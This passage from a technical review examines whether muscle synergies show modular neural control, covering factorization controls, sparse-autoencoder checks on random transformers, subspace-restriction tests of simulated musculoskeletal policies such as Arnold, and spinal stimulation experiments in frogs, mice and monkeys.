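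Even that experiment would rule out only the body as the source of the patterns. A nervous system that always minimized effort would also use a small part of the space, and it could do so without modules, as de Rugy and colleagues' simulated wrist did. De Groote, Jonkers and Duysens (2014), in *Task constraints and minimization of muscle effort*, obtained a small number of synergies from simulated walking in the same way. Because recorded EMG and computed optimal activity yield similar synergies, *A model-based approach to predict muscle synergies using optimization* factorizes the computed activity instead. This similarity is convenient for engineers, but it also means that the synergies cannot be used to tell which kind of controller produced them.

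*On neuromechanical approaches for the study of biological and robotic grasp* calls the two possibilities "prescriptive" and "descriptive" synergies. The nervous system imposes prescriptive synergies as a strategy. Descriptive synergies only summarise the reduction in dimensions expected of any successful controller, because it has to choose from the limited set of actions that work.

*Empirical Evaluation of Voluntarily Activatable Muscle Synergies* accepts that synergies can reflect the task. In its experiment, people could activate all the extracted synergies at will only when there were four or fewer, and the task had four directions. The paper still favours hierarchical control, because the limits on which patterns people could produce fitted that account better than they fitted separate optimal control of each muscle.

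### Replies from nerves and injuries

Besides comparing dimensions, Bizzi and Cheung cite several findings that they think mechanics cannot easily explain. In the most direct one, researchers cut the sensory nerves from frogs' hind limbs. The muscles could no longer react to stretch, but the synergies used in locomotion persisted, as did the patterns of force that spinal stimulation produces. This is strong evidence that stretch responses are not the whole explanation of frog synergies. The task could still contribute, because a frog without sensation in its legs has to choose muscle patterns that move them.

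The evidence from stroke patients is harder to interpret. In people with mild to moderate impairment, the synergies of the affected arm resembled those of the other arm, although the two arms performed very differently. Bizzi and Cheung take this to mean that synergies lie in the brainstem or spinal cord, below the damage, and that the injured cortex activates them wrongly. But Kutch and Valero-Cuevas point out that a person's two arms have similar mechanics, which could produce similar synergies without a contribution from the spinal cord.

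A later study avoids this difficulty because it found differences between the arms. Some synergies of the affected arm looked like several healthy ones merged together, and others looked like fragments of a healthy one. Merging increased with the severity of impairment, and fragmentation increased with time since the stroke. Since the skeleton had not changed, Bizzi and Cheung conclude that the nervous system is a major source of the synergies' structure. That seems right, but damage would alter the output of any controller, modular or not. An optimal controller that could no longer control some muscles precisely might also produce fewer distinct patterns.

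Patients also move differently, which might itself alter their synergies. The simulation study *Motor modules are largely unaffected by pathological walking biomechanics* gives some reason to doubt this for walking, since its main result is the one in its title. The task also matters. *The role of muscle synergies and task constraints* found fewer synergies in people who had had a stroke, but less constrained tasks brought out a wider range of synergies. A count from one narrow task may therefore understate what a damaged nervous system can do.

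Bizzi and Cheung's remaining argument comes from infants. Babies are born with a few basic patterns of leg activity, and toddlers add new ones, whose timing keeps changing for years. Bizzi and Cheung propose that sensory feedback tunes the spinal modules to each child's body until they match its mechanics. The proposal is plausible, and it explains why some synergies differ between people. But both sides then predict a close match between synergies and mechanics, so finding one cannot decide between them. The new patterns might equally reflect new demands, since a toddler, unlike a newborn, has to support its own weight.

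### Recovering synergies that researchers put in

Positive controls test whether factorization finds modules when they exist. In *Evaluation of Matrix Factorisation Approaches for Muscle Synergy Extraction*, Ebied, Kinney-Lang and colleagues (2018) generated artificial recordings from four known synergies, each a random list of positive numbers. For each synergy's strength over time, they used a real EMG trace picked at random from a database of hand and wrist movements. They compared NMF, PCA and two other algorithms while varying the noise, the number of muscles and the sparsity of the synergies, meaning how many muscles had a value of zero in each.

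The number of muscles had the strongest effect. With 8 or 12 muscles, NMF gave the closest match to the true synergies. With only four muscles for four synergies, all the algorithms did badly, and when the synergies were also sparse, NMF's matches were mostly worse than random ones. Otherwise, sparse synergies were easier to recover. Noise within the tested range did not significantly affect the quality of the recovered synergies, but the noisiest recordings made it harder to estimate how many synergies there were.

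Ebied and colleagues acknowledge that using positive synergies may have favoured NMF. Their recordings were also unusually easy to analyse because the synergies' strengths came from unrelated people and movements, so no task linked one synergy to another. In a real task, the strengths often rise and fall together, which can hide the synergies completely. For example, if a task always requires the earlier synergies (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) in equal amounts, the muscles' activity is always a multiple of (1, 2, 1), and the recordings can support only the conclusion that there is one synergy.

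In *The number and choice of muscles* (2013), Steele, Tresch and Perreault used a musculoskeletal model to calculate the muscle activity needed to push with the arm held still. The synergies they found depended on which muscles they analysed. Choosing the muscles capable of the greatest force brought the results closer to those from the full set, so researchers with a limited number of electrodes could prioritise those muscles.

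Their next study, *Consequences of biomechanically constrained tasks* (2015), imposed known synergies on simulated muscles. In one setting, the synergies' strengths were random and there was no task. In the other, a musculoskeletal model had to use the synergies to perform a mechanically constrained task. The researchers applied five common factorization algorithms and scored how well the recovered synergies matched the imposed ones, with 0 as chance and 1 as a perfect match. Some algorithms scored above 0.7 without a task, but similarity fell to between 0.3 and 0.4 with the task. The algorithms recovered synergies less accurately when the strengths were more correlated, and a constrained task increases those correlations.

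This failure is the reverse of the one in the cadaver fingers. Mechanical constraints can make synergies appear in a system that has none, or distort the synergies of a system that has some. Explained variance can be high in both cases, so a high value doesn't rule out either error.

Steele and colleagues advise researchers to choose experiments that include the natural variability of muscle activity, rather than repeating the same stereotyped movement. More variable strengths improved recovery in the simulations, although they did not fully overcome the effects of the constraints. For the robot arm, this would mean varying the height of the handles, the weight of the doors and the stiffness of the drawers, and perhaps knocking the arm during a pull. Repeatedly opening one standard door would add very little variation, even if it produced a lot of data.

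Bizzi and Cheung also argue that the synergies are probably not artifacts of one algorithm's assumptions, because most factorization algorithms, except PCA, perform comparably on simulated and real recordings. That inference is reasonable, but the coupling in a cadaver finger comes from the route of its tendons and is in the data whichever algorithm one uses. These results therefore suggest that agreement among algorithms isn't enough to show that synergies come from neural control.

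### Predicting muscle activity from effort

A negative control can produce the right number of components and still predict the wrong muscle activity. Borzelli, Berger and colleagues (2013) therefore compared two controllers by the muscle patterns they predicted, in *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation*. Participants pushed against a fixed splint towards 32 targets spread over a sphere, using a fifth of their maximum force, while electrodes recorded 17 shoulder and elbow muscles. For each of the eight people whose recordings were good enough to analyse, six or seven synergies reproduced the muscle activity well.

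The researchers also estimated a table H, which gives the force that each muscle's activity adds at the hand. For a required force f, one model looked for the muscle activity m that minimised

m₁² + m₂² + … + m₁₇², subject to f = Hm

The other could only combine the extracted synergies, and minimised the effort of using them:

c₁² + c₂² + … + c_N², subject to f = HWc

A model that minimised effort over individual muscles explained 2 percent of the variation in the recorded patterns. Minimising effort over synergies explained 65 percent, and fitting the synergies' strengths directly to the recordings explained 95 percent. The participants also tensed opposing muscles much more than the individual-muscle model predicted. Borzelli and colleagues conclude that people combine synergies, but not in the way that takes the least effort.

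This result is compatible with that of de Rugy and colleagues, whose simulated effort-minimising wrist gave factorization results close to those of real people. Different patterns of muscle activity can give similar explained variance, and an arm with 17 recorded muscles offers more ways to depart from minimum effort than a wrist with five. Borzelli and colleagues' result is evidence against one alternative to synergies, a controller that minimises the sum of squared muscle activity. It is weaker evidence against a controller that also tenses muscles to steady the arm, or one that repeats old habits, as Loeb proposes.

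The comparison also favoured the synergy model because its synergies came from the same recordings it had to predict. Borzelli and colleagues partly addressed this by generating 200 sets of random synergies per person from shuffled data. The real synergies predicted muscle activity better in all eight people, so having few components was not enough to match their accuracy. But the shuffling also erased any relations between muscles that the body and the task imposed. A harder test would extract synergies from some directions of force and use them to predict muscle activity in the others.

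### Sparse autoencoders on transformers that have learned nothing

Researchers who study transformers have an unusually simple negative control, because they can replace all of a network's weights with random numbers. The randomized network has the same architecture and can process the same text, but it has no learned skills.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and trained SAEs on the layers of each trained model and of several random versions. Some versions had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and another used Pythia's own weights from before training. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each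 token, so a repeated word gave the model a different input each time.

The interpretability test used 100 features sampled from each SAE. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each feature based on text that activated it. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and used the description to classify each mark as correct or incorrect. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random weights. The gap between the two was wider in smaller models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers.

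A feature that describes a random network well has to get its meaning from somewhere, and the likeliest source is the text. Each word appears only occasionally, and a random network still gives it a fairly consistent pattern of activations. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which an input x is a mixture of a few active features z, plus noise:

x = Dz + noise

Multiplying by any table of weights W gives

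Wx = (WD)z + new noise

The output still mixes the same few features, but in new directions. The muscle example is similar because the table R maps the two dimensions of the joint movement onto six muscles. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they left open which effect is more important.

The features did differ in one way that the usual scores did not capture. In random networks, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. One would expect this if the later features represented more abstract ideas. Heap and colleagues measured this spread and recommend similar measures, along with routine comparisons against random networks. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained transformers, and they cite work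 by Karvonen and colleagues on chess, where SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

When testing for reuse, the main danger is that two tasks share input. Suppose the robot arm takes written instructions, and an SAE feature is active for both "open the door by its handle" and "open the drawer by its handle". The feature might belong to a grasping routine, or it might respond only to the word "handle". If a similar feature appears when the policy's weights are random, the overlap cannot be evidence of a shared skill.

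Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the transformer unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE, fixing either the directions of its features or the pattern of when they were active. These SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones on three standard measures, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting properties of the text from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing the model's behaviour by editing features. This shows that a good score need not come from anything the SAE learned, which is a separate problem from Heap and colleagues' finding that good features need not come from anything the transformer learned.

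Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control, using artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, although they explained about 71 percent of the variance.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies both kinds of control to the benchmarks themselves. It uses artificial data with 16,384 known features. Alongside 35 ordinary SAEs of five designs, it includes two with random weights, one whose learned features are in the wrong order, and an "oracle" that contains 4,096 of the true features and their exact strengths. A benchmark that failed to rank the oracle clearly above the random and misordered SAEs would be useless for deciding which features are real.

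### What a factorization result needs

Suppose factorizing the robot arm's motor commands gives five components, and opening doors and opening drawers share four of them. Before counting this as evidence of modules, a researcher would need to know what the same analysis gives for the same arm under other kinds of control.

1. Calculate commands for both tasks with an optimiser that sets each motor separately. Train separate policies for doors and drawers as well, so that the two tasks cannot share any part of a network. Factorize both sets of commands with the same scaling, threshold and number of recordings.
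2. Build a policy with a known grasping module that both tasks use, and check that the analysis recovers it. If it does not, make the doors and drawers more varied. If it still does not, the analysis cannot show whether the original policy has such a module.
3. Repeat the comparison with several random seeds. The original policy's result is interesting only if it lies outside the range of results from the systems without shared modules.
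4. Extract the components from some doors and drawers, and test whether they predict the commands for others better than the optimiser does.

MyoDex's separately trained experts already provide part of this comparison. If the single policy has more shared synergies than these experts do, only the excess could count as evidence that it uses shared modules.

Even a result that passed all these checks would not show whether there is one shared grasping module or two copies of it, because the commands would be the same in either case.

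## Restricting a simulated body to its own components

Factorization describes commands that a policy has already sent. Control-subspace inactivation (CSI) tests whether the extracted components are enough to do the task, by making the policy act with only some of them. For a policy that controls a simulated hand with 39 muscles, the steps are:

1. Run the policy many times and record all 39 muscle commands at every moment.
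2. Extract components from the recording, usually with PCA, and rank them by the variance they explain.
3. Run the policy again, but replace each new command with the closest one that the first k components can produce.
4. Measure how well the policy does the task. Repeat for every k from 1 to 39, and plot performance against k.

With PCA, the replacement in step 3 is

m′ = m̄ + UUᵀ(m − m̄)

Here m is the command the policy chose, m̄ is the policy's average command, and U is a table whose k columns are the components, each scaled to length 1. Multiplying by Uᵀ gives the strength of each component, and multiplying by U turns the k strengths back into a command of 39 values. When k is 39, m′ equals m.

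Unlike de Rugy and colleagues' wrist reconstructions, the restricted policy receives new observations after each altered command.

Components that explain most of the variance in the recordings may still perform the task poorly, because a component that explains little variance can be essential to the task. Suppose two opposing muscles receive the commands s + d and s − d, where s and d vary independently. The common part, s, stiffens the joint, and only d turns it. If the standard deviation of s is ten times that of d, the component (1, 1) explains 99 percent of the variance, and most researchers would add no more components. But a policy restricted to that component could stiffen the joint but not adjust the force that turns it.

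The k at which performance recovers is an upper limit on the number of components the policy needs, because CSI adds components in order of variance. If a task depends only on the first and thirtieth components, performance stays low until k reaches 30, even though those two would have been enough.

### Hands, legs and a penalty kick

Chiappa, Tano and colleagues (2024) introduced CSI in *Acquiring musculoskeletal skills with curriculum-based reinforcement learning*, which describes their winning entry in the first MyoChallenge, a competition in controlling simulated bodies. Their policy uses the 39-muscle hand to roll two Baoding balls around each other in the palm. A few components described the hand's joint movements, as they do in people, although nothing in the training favoured low-dimensional solutions. But when the researchers used CSI to inactivate parts of the control signal, they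 found that more dimensions contributed to performance than a traditional synergy analysis suggested.

Walking gave a similar result. Simos, Chiappa and Mathis (2025), in *Reinforcement learning-based motion imitation for physiologically plausible musculoskeletal motor control*, trained a policy called KINESIS to control 80 leg muscles. It first learned to imitate 1.9 hours of recorded human walking, turning and running, and then to walk to a randomly placed target. Relatively few components explained much of the variance in its muscle activity on the target task, but the researchers had to include "almost all dimensions" to restore its performance.

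*MyoChallenge 2025* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a policy that takes football penalties. Its developers started from one of KINESIS's walking networks and retrained it on a body with legs and a torso. The policy's commands had 292 dimensions. Across 1,000 recorded attempts, 50 components explained 95.03 percent of the variance, but the policy needed at least 120 to reach 95 percent of its normal performance. The 70 or more extra components together accounted for less than 5 percent of the variance. Normal performance was modest. The policy scored from about a third of its penalties, with a slow approach and a small kick.

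Wang and colleagues suggest that low dimensionality is a consequence of good motor control, not a requirement for it. This policy clearly did not work by setting the strengths of 50 synergies. But CSI does not test whether the task could be done that way, because it removes components from a policy that learned with all of them. A policy trained with only 50 from the start might score just as often.

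The simulations may also exaggerate how many components a real body needs. Simos and colleagues acknowledge that KINESIS receives instant, noise-free information about its own body. Such a policy can rely on tiny adjustments that noise might drown out in a nervous system. The comparison between variance and performance is still informative, but one shouldn't treat 120 of 292 as an estimate for a human footballer.

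### Arnold

All three of these studies tested one task at a time. In *Arnold*, An, Chiappa and colleagues (2025) applied CSI to a single policy that does many tasks, to test whether different tasks need the same components. The policy, also called Arnold, is a transformer with about 4.5 million parameters that does 14 tasks with four simulated bodies. Three of the tasks are bending an elbow with six muscles, moving objects with a 63-muscle arm, and walking to a target with 80 leg muscles. The other 11 use the 39-muscle hand. Five of these involve pointing a particular finger at a target, two involve turning a pen or a die to a given orientation, and four are versions of the Baoding task.

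Since each body has different muscles and senses, An and colleagues describe every input with words from a vocabulary of 214. Each word has a learned list of numbers, and the policy labels an input with the sum of its words' lists. For example, the label for the length of the right soleus, a calf muscle, is the sum of the lists for "right", "soleus", "muscle" and "length". The transformer then produces a list of 128 numbers for each muscle it controls, and a single linear formula converts each list into a command.

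Arnold learned mostly by imitation. For each task, An and colleagues had an "expert" policy trained on that task alone. As Arnold acted, the expert produced the command it would have given in the same situation, and training reduced the squared difference between their commands. The researchers then trained copies of Arnold on individual tasks by reinforcement learning, and trained the original to imitate the improved copies. The final policy averaged 104.7 percent of the experts' performance, measured by the fraction of time the hand, body or object was where the task required.

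For the 11 hand tasks, An and colleagues extracted a separate set of components from each task's commands and a shared set from the pooled commands of all 11 tasks. They ran 100 episodes per task with each number of components. Relatively few of a task's own components were enough to restore full performance, particularly in the pointing tasks, but substantially more of the shared components were needed. PCA and NMF gave consistent results. For both sets, explained variance underestimated the number of components the tasks needed.

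An and colleagues conclude from this and the comparisons described below that Arnold has a suitable solution for each task but no universal set of muscle patterns.

They also analysed Arnold's walking as physiologists analyse human gait, using 14 leg muscles over a standardised step cycle. Four components explained 94.7 percent of the variance, and some resembled components found in people. Yet KINESIS, the expert that Arnold copied for walking, needed almost all of its 80 dimensions to reach a target. The two analyses are not directly comparable, because the gait analysis omits most of the muscles and many of the small corrections made from step to step. But they illustrate how a physiologist could find four gait components in a policy whose control is much more complicated.

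### Was the restricted policy just out of practice?

A policy might fail under CSI even with enough components, because the altered commands can bring the body into positions that never occurred during training. An and colleagues therefore let policies practise under the restriction. Retraining Arnold would have taken too much computing, so they trained a small separate network on each of the 14 tasks, then restricted its commands to a low-dimensional subspace and trained it for another 5 million steps.

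When the extra practice used reinforcement learning, performance on several tasks, including bending the elbow, pointing, and the two simpler Baoding tasks, recovered with fewer components than the original test had indicated. Some components that CSI counted as necessary were therefore necessary only to the policy as first trained. On harder tasks, including walking and moving objects, the same practice made performance worse. An and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the learning problem, since there was no other obvious reason for more practice to make a policy worse.

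They also trained the policies further to copy the expert, which mostly left the curves unchanged. This suggests that unfamiliar positions weren't the main problem, because the expert supplied a command in every position the policy reached. The result is weaker evidence that the restricted policies could do no better. Copying rewards a policy for matching the expert's command closely, and within a fixed subspace the closest match is the projection that CSI already applies, so copying alone is unlikely to produce a different way of turning the balls.

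An and colleagues reasonably describe CSI as an upper bound on the number of dimensions a task requires, but every network in this check learned one task with its own restricted set of commands. Nobody trained Arnold on all 11 hand tasks with one small set of commands, which would show whether the tasks can share one. Some researchers supply a policy with ready-made synergies as its only means of acting, though usually to speed up learning.

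### Twelve modules among six tasks

A recording pooled across tasks can need more components than any single task does, even if every module is reused. Suppose a controller has 12 modules, each with its own muscle pattern. Six tasks use four modules each, and every module serves two tasks. Each task needs four components, and the pooled recording needs 12. Someone who compared only these two numbers might wrongly call the components task-specific. If the tasks had shared no modules, the pooled recording would have needed 24.

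The useful comparison is therefore between the pooled number of components and the sum of the separate numbers, but Arnold's hand has too few muscles to make it properly. If each of the 11 tasks needed only four components and shared none of them, the total would be 44, but the hand has only 39 muscles. A pooled number close to 39 could come from tasks with nothing in common or from a large library with plenty of reuse. Pooled PCA also complicates the comparison because it puts the patterns with the most variance across all the tasks first, so a task that uses weak commands may need components far down the list.

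Nor would a pooled number of 12 prove that the six tasks reuse modules, since duplicates would produce the same 12 patterns.

An and colleagues also compared the tasks in pairs, using two measures. Projected variance difference measures how well the components from one task explain the variance in another's commands. Principal angle difference measures the angles between the two sets of components. The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other:

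cos θ₁ = max uᵀv

Here u and v are unit vectors, one from each subspace. Each later angle is the smallest between unit vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace. A direction shared by both tasks gives an angle of 0°, and if the subspaces are completely perpendicular, every angle is 90°.

By both measures, the differences between tasks done by Arnold were far larger than the differences between policies doing the same task. These policies included separately trained versions of Arnold, the original experts, and networks with Arnold's design that had copied a single expert.

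Calculating the angles for the six imaginary tasks helps show whether this excludes partial sharing. The table assumes that all the modules' patterns are perpendicular, and it averages the four principal angles for each of the 15 pairs of tasks.

| How the tasks use modules | Pooled components | Average angle across pairs | Standard deviation across pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six use the same four | 4 | 0° | 0° |
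| Each shares one module with each of four other tasks | 12 | 72° | 9° |
| Three couples, each with its own four modules | 12 | 72° | 36° |
| No sharing | 24 | 90° | 0° |

In the second and third rows, every module is reused, but the average angle is much closer to the value for no sharing than for complete sharing. If the same controller were trained twice and learned the same patterns, the angle between its two versions of a task would be near zero. The tasks would then differ far more than the policies, as An and colleagues found. Their result is evidence against one small set of patterns common to all the hand tasks, but it is consistent with a library whose parts each serve a few tasks.

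The individual angles would be more informative than their average. Arnold's 11 hand tasks form 55 pairs, and An and colleagues plot the mean and spread across pairs for each number of components. A list of angles for every pair could show whether turning a pen and turning a die share two directions, or whether the four Baoding tasks share nearly all of theirs. Such a list would need a baseline from unrelated patterns. In a 39-muscle hand, any two sets of 20 components must share at least one direction, because at most 39 directions can be independent.

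### Why copies of the same experts look alike

The similarity between policies is less surprising given how they learned. Arnold's training penalised any difference between its commands and the experts'. If Arnold copied them well, it had to reproduce their low-dimensional patterns too, whatever happened inside the network. Every policy in the comparison was either one of these experts or derived from them. Reinforcement learning later improved some of the commands, but it started from the copied policy and used a very low learning rate.

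An and colleagues also ran CSI with components extracted from the experts' commands and found similar performance curves. A test that gives much the same result for one network as for 11 separate ones can't show whether the single network reuses anything. The similar curves do show that putting the tasks in one network did not, by itself, make their muscle patterns more alike.

Each expert learned its task separately, so nothing in their training encouraged common patterns. Arnold was trained more like the student network in the MyoDex study, which shared fewer synergies across tasks than MyoDex did. Arnold's task-specific patterns might therefore come from how it was trained, which An and colleagues list as a possible cause alongside the tasks themselves.

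Another possible explanation is that Arnold was large enough to hold a separate solution for each task, whereas a smaller network might have to share solutions across tasks. An and colleagues trained three smaller versions, with about 891,000, 386,000 and 104,000 parameters, the smallest having 2.3 percent as many as the full network. These networks kept considerable performance on all but the most complex tasks, and their muscle patterns were as task-specific as Arnold's. An and colleagues take this to mean that the patterns reflect the structure of the tasks and not spare capacity.

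That conclusion seems right for the muscle patterns, but it doesn't extend to the networks' internals. A small network that copies the experts accurately will produce their muscle patterns even if it has been forced to use the same internal parts for many tasks. The fact that such a small network can do several tasks is only a slight reason to suspect internal sharing, because the full-sized network may have been much larger than 14 separate solutions required.

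### Sharing further upstream

An and colleagues suggest that universal strategies may lie "further upstream", in the processing before the muscle commands. In the finger tasks, for example, pointing the index finger and pointing the little finger rely largely on different muscles, so their commands would occupy different subspaces even if the same routine calculated how far each fingertip had to move. Similarly, the robot arm might use one routine to find a handle and plan a grasp, but send different motor commands for a low drawer and a high door. CSI on the motor commands would miss the shared routine in both cases.

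Some parts of Arnold are shared by design. The formula that converts each muscle's 128 numbers into a command uses the same weights for every muscle and every task. Doubling those weights would double their contribution to every command, so the formula meets the definition of reuse. But it only reads out the answer, which isn't a motor skill in the usual sense. The suggestion is interesting only if the earlier layers contain something more specific, such as a routine for steadying an object while the fingers move.

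The best evidence for upstream sharing is that Arnold learned new tasks faster after practising others. An and colleagues trained it on ten tasks and held out four: pointing the middle finger, pointing the little finger, turning a pen and turning a die. They then trained the network on each held-out task separately, with a mixture of copying and reinforcement learning. On all four tasks, the pretrained network reached expert performance substantially earlier than one that started from random weights. The benefit was largest for the pen and the die, which take the longest to learn from scratch.

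The earlier training had left something useful in the network, but the experiment doesn't show what. The network could not do any of the new tasks without further training. It may have kept a routine for manipulating objects from the Baoding tasks, or only good labels for the hand's muscles and joints. An and colleagues recognise that the benefit may come from a better starting point and general principles of control, not from redirecting skills the network already had. Pretraining a network only on walking and measuring how much of the advantage remains would help narrow this down.

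An and colleagues also tested the common vocabulary directly by giving each task its own version. Average performance after the copying stage fell from 98 to 68 percent of the experts' level, so shared labels evidently help. Knowledge about particular muscles cannot be the whole reason, because walking performance fell the most, from 91 to 17 percent, and no other task uses the leg muscles. Walking might have lost the benefit of general labels such as "length" and "velocity", which other tasks would have helped to train, or separate vocabularies might just take longer to learn.

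After copying all the experts, Arnold also did better on three of four measures of smoothness, which covered hand movement and muscle commands, than a network of the same design that copied one expert at a time. An and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a general principle of control. But a network that imitates many experts at once may average away some of their abrupt changes, which would make its output smoother even if it had learned no common routine for smooth movement.

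How well these results apply to animals depends partly on how realistic the simulations are. KINESIS's muscle activity matched EMG from nine people better than two earlier policies' activity did, and Arnold's matched the same kind of recordings better than KINESIS's. Neither matched people as well as people matched one another. This is some reason to take the simulated muscle patterns seriously, but similar activity doesn't imply a similar controller. For questions about trained agents, the copied experts are a bigger problem than the simulated bodies, because the experts largely determined the patterns that the test measured.

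An and colleagues have already provided a partial control for this by training another version of Arnold on all 14 tasks with reinforcement learning alone. It never managed to move objects and hardly walked, but it averaged 83 percent of the experts' performance in the five pointing tasks. Comparing its pointing patterns with Arnold's would show whether tasks share more when the agent has not learned its commands from experts. Researchers could also apply the same kind of restriction upstream of the commands, to the lists of 128 numbers, and test whether internal components extracted while the hand turns a pen are enough for it to turn a die.

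## Stimulating, silencing and recording inside the nervous system

Physiologists cannot tell from muscle commands whether tasks share a routine further upstream, so they also work inside the spinal cord and brain. If stimulating a few neurons makes several muscles contract in a fixed pattern, those neurons can produce the pattern. To test whether the animal relies on them, researchers must silence the same neurons during an ordinary movement and see what is lost. Recording does not disturb the animal's behaviour, but it shows only which neurons are active alongside which muscles.

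### Force fields in the frog

Bizzi, Giszter and colleagues (1995), in *Modular organization of motor behavior in the frog's spinal cord*, review the experiments that made spinal modules a serious proposal. The researchers cut off the frog's spinal cord from its brain and then followed these steps:

1. Clamp the spine and pelvis, and attach the right ankle to a force sensor at a fixed position.
2. Measure the leg's resting force. Then pass a weak current through an electrode in the middle layers of the lower spinal cord for about 300 milliseconds, and measure the force again.
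3. Move the ankle to a new position and stimulate the same site. Repeat for nine to 16 positions.
4. Draw an arrow at each position for the direction and size of the force, and estimate the arrows in between.

The result is a force field, a map of the force the leg exerts at each position. The force varies because the muscles' length and leverage change with position, and because reflexes adjust the muscles' activity. In 80 percent of cases, the forces converged on a single equilibrium point, where the force was zero and a free leg would have come to rest. After the researchers subtracted the resting forces, the fields fell into four types, each from a different region of the lower spinal cord.

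They then stimulated two sites, A and B, at the same time. If the two fields simply add, the force at each position x should be

F(x) = F_A(x) + F_B(x)

For example, suppose the ankle can move only along a line. Site A produces a force of −x, which pulls the ankle to position 0, and site B produces 4 − x, which pulls it to position 4. Together they produce 4 − 2x, which pulls it to position 2. If site B's field doubles in strength, the equilibrium moves to about 2.7. By adjusting the two strengths, a brain could hold the ankle anywhere between 0 and 4.

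The measured field closely matched the sum, with a correlation above 0.9, in 87.8 percent of pairs. Bizzi and colleagues suggested that the fields are motor primitives (proposed building blocks of movement) and that the brain combines a few of them to produce a wide range of movements.

The current might have excited axons passing the electrode on their way from the brain or the leg. But the fields hardly changed in frogs tested up to six weeks after spinal surgery, and they persisted without the leg's sensory nerves. Philippe Saltiel and Bizzi also replaced the current with NMDA, a chemical that excites nerve cells but not passing axons. The resulting forces matched those from electrical stimulation in 68 percent of cases.

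*Critical Points and Traveling Wave in Locomotion* reports that only 24 percent of the sites responded in the NMDA experiments. A minority of these sites produced a steady force in one of four directions. More often, the leg alternated rhythmically between such forces. So even if modules exist, a site in the cord need not correspond to a single module.

### Forces from separate muscles also add

Muscles can produce summation without modules, which weakens it as evidence for them. If the ankle's position fixes every joint angle, the forces from two independently controlled muscles must add, but they may not if the joints can still move at a given ankle position. Bizzi and colleagues tested a leg whose joints could move this way and found, to their surprise, that forces from directly stimulated muscles still mostly added.

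Mice provide a clearer comparison. Caggiano, Cheung and Bizzi (2016), in *An Optogenetic Demonstration of Motor Modularity in the Mammalian Spinal Cord*, used optogenetics, which makes chosen types of neuron respond to light. In one strain of mice, light activated motor neurons, which connect directly to muscles. In another, it mainly activated excitatory interneurons, which connect to other neurons. They lit two sites at once and looked for the weighted sum of the separate fields that best fitted the result.

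Both fields contributed in 27 of 31 cases for motor neurons and 45 of 58 for interneurons. In these cases, the average similarity between the combined field and the weighted sum was 0.90 for motor neurons and 0.86 for interneurons, and the difference was not significant. Since summation was at least as common when the light bypassed the interneurons, it cannot by itself show that interneurons form modules.

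The shapes of the fields are better evidence. Bizzi and colleagues measured the force fields of 11 frog leg muscles and simulated 20,000 random combinations of them. Only 8.4 percent had an equilibrium point within the leg's measured range, so randomly activated motor neurons would rarely produce the fields seen in frogs. In the mice, the arrows were parallel in 57 percent of the fields from motor neurons but only 33 percent of those from interneurons. The interneurons seem to coordinate the muscles in ways that activating neighbouring motor neurons does not.

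The fields were less orderly in mice than in frogs, however. Only 16.5 percent of the interneuron fields in mice had an equilibrium point within the measured area, compared with 80 percent of the fields in frogs, although the frog figure includes resting forces, so the comparison is not exact. Interneurons also interacted in ways that summation did not capture. In 13 of the 58 cases, the best fit gave one site no weight, and in nine of those 13, the other site's field still matched the combined field poorly.

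### The monkey's arm

In *Forelimb force direction and magnitude independently controlled by spinal modules*, Yaron, Kowalski and colleagues (2020) repeated the frog experiment on the arms of anaesthetised macaques, with the wrist held in seven positions. For 23 of 30 pairs of sites, the force field from stimulating both sites together had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the sum of the separate fields. Cosine similarity ignores the overall strength of the force, which the paper gives as both 2.6 and 4.7 times the expected force on average. In frogs, the force had been close to the sum.

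A similarity above 0.9 is also fairly easy to reach. In 16 of the 30 monkey pairs and 24 of the 41 frog pairs, the combined field was that similar to the field from just one of the two sites. The sum of the two sites' fields was still the better match in most pairs, but sometimes only slightly. In frogs, the average similarity was 0.938 for the sum and 0.905 for the closer single site.

The muscles followed the rule less well than the force did. Yaron and colleagues identified two muscles, one at the shoulder and one at the elbow, whose activity was most closely related to the direction of the force. Their combined activity had a similarity of 0.91 to the sum. For all 12 recorded muscles, the similarity was only 0.44, compared with 0.23 by chance. The wrist and finger muscles responded almost six times as strongly as predicted. The force at the wrist depends little on those muscles, so it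 could follow the rule even when the full muscle pattern did not.

Yaron and colleagues conclude that modules combine linearly to set the direction of the force, while some shared mechanism amplifies it. They may be right, and two fixed synergies amplified by different amounts would not match a plain sum. But the force measurements cannot establish this for muscles that barely affect the sensor. Similarly, two routines in a robot policy might appear to combine simply if a researcher measured the gripper's position but not how tightly it closed.

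Their comparison of species includes one clear exception, an earlier experiment on cats that found linear summation in none of six cases. In four of those cases, the researchers had stimulated the side opposite the leg, and Yaron and colleagues suggest that summation may hold only within one side of the cord.

### Do animals use these patterns?

Electrical stimulation of the spinal cord may make neighbouring neurons fire together when they would never do so during movement, so the patterns of muscle activity it evokes could be artificial. Researchers can check this by comparing the evoked patterns with natural muscle activity.

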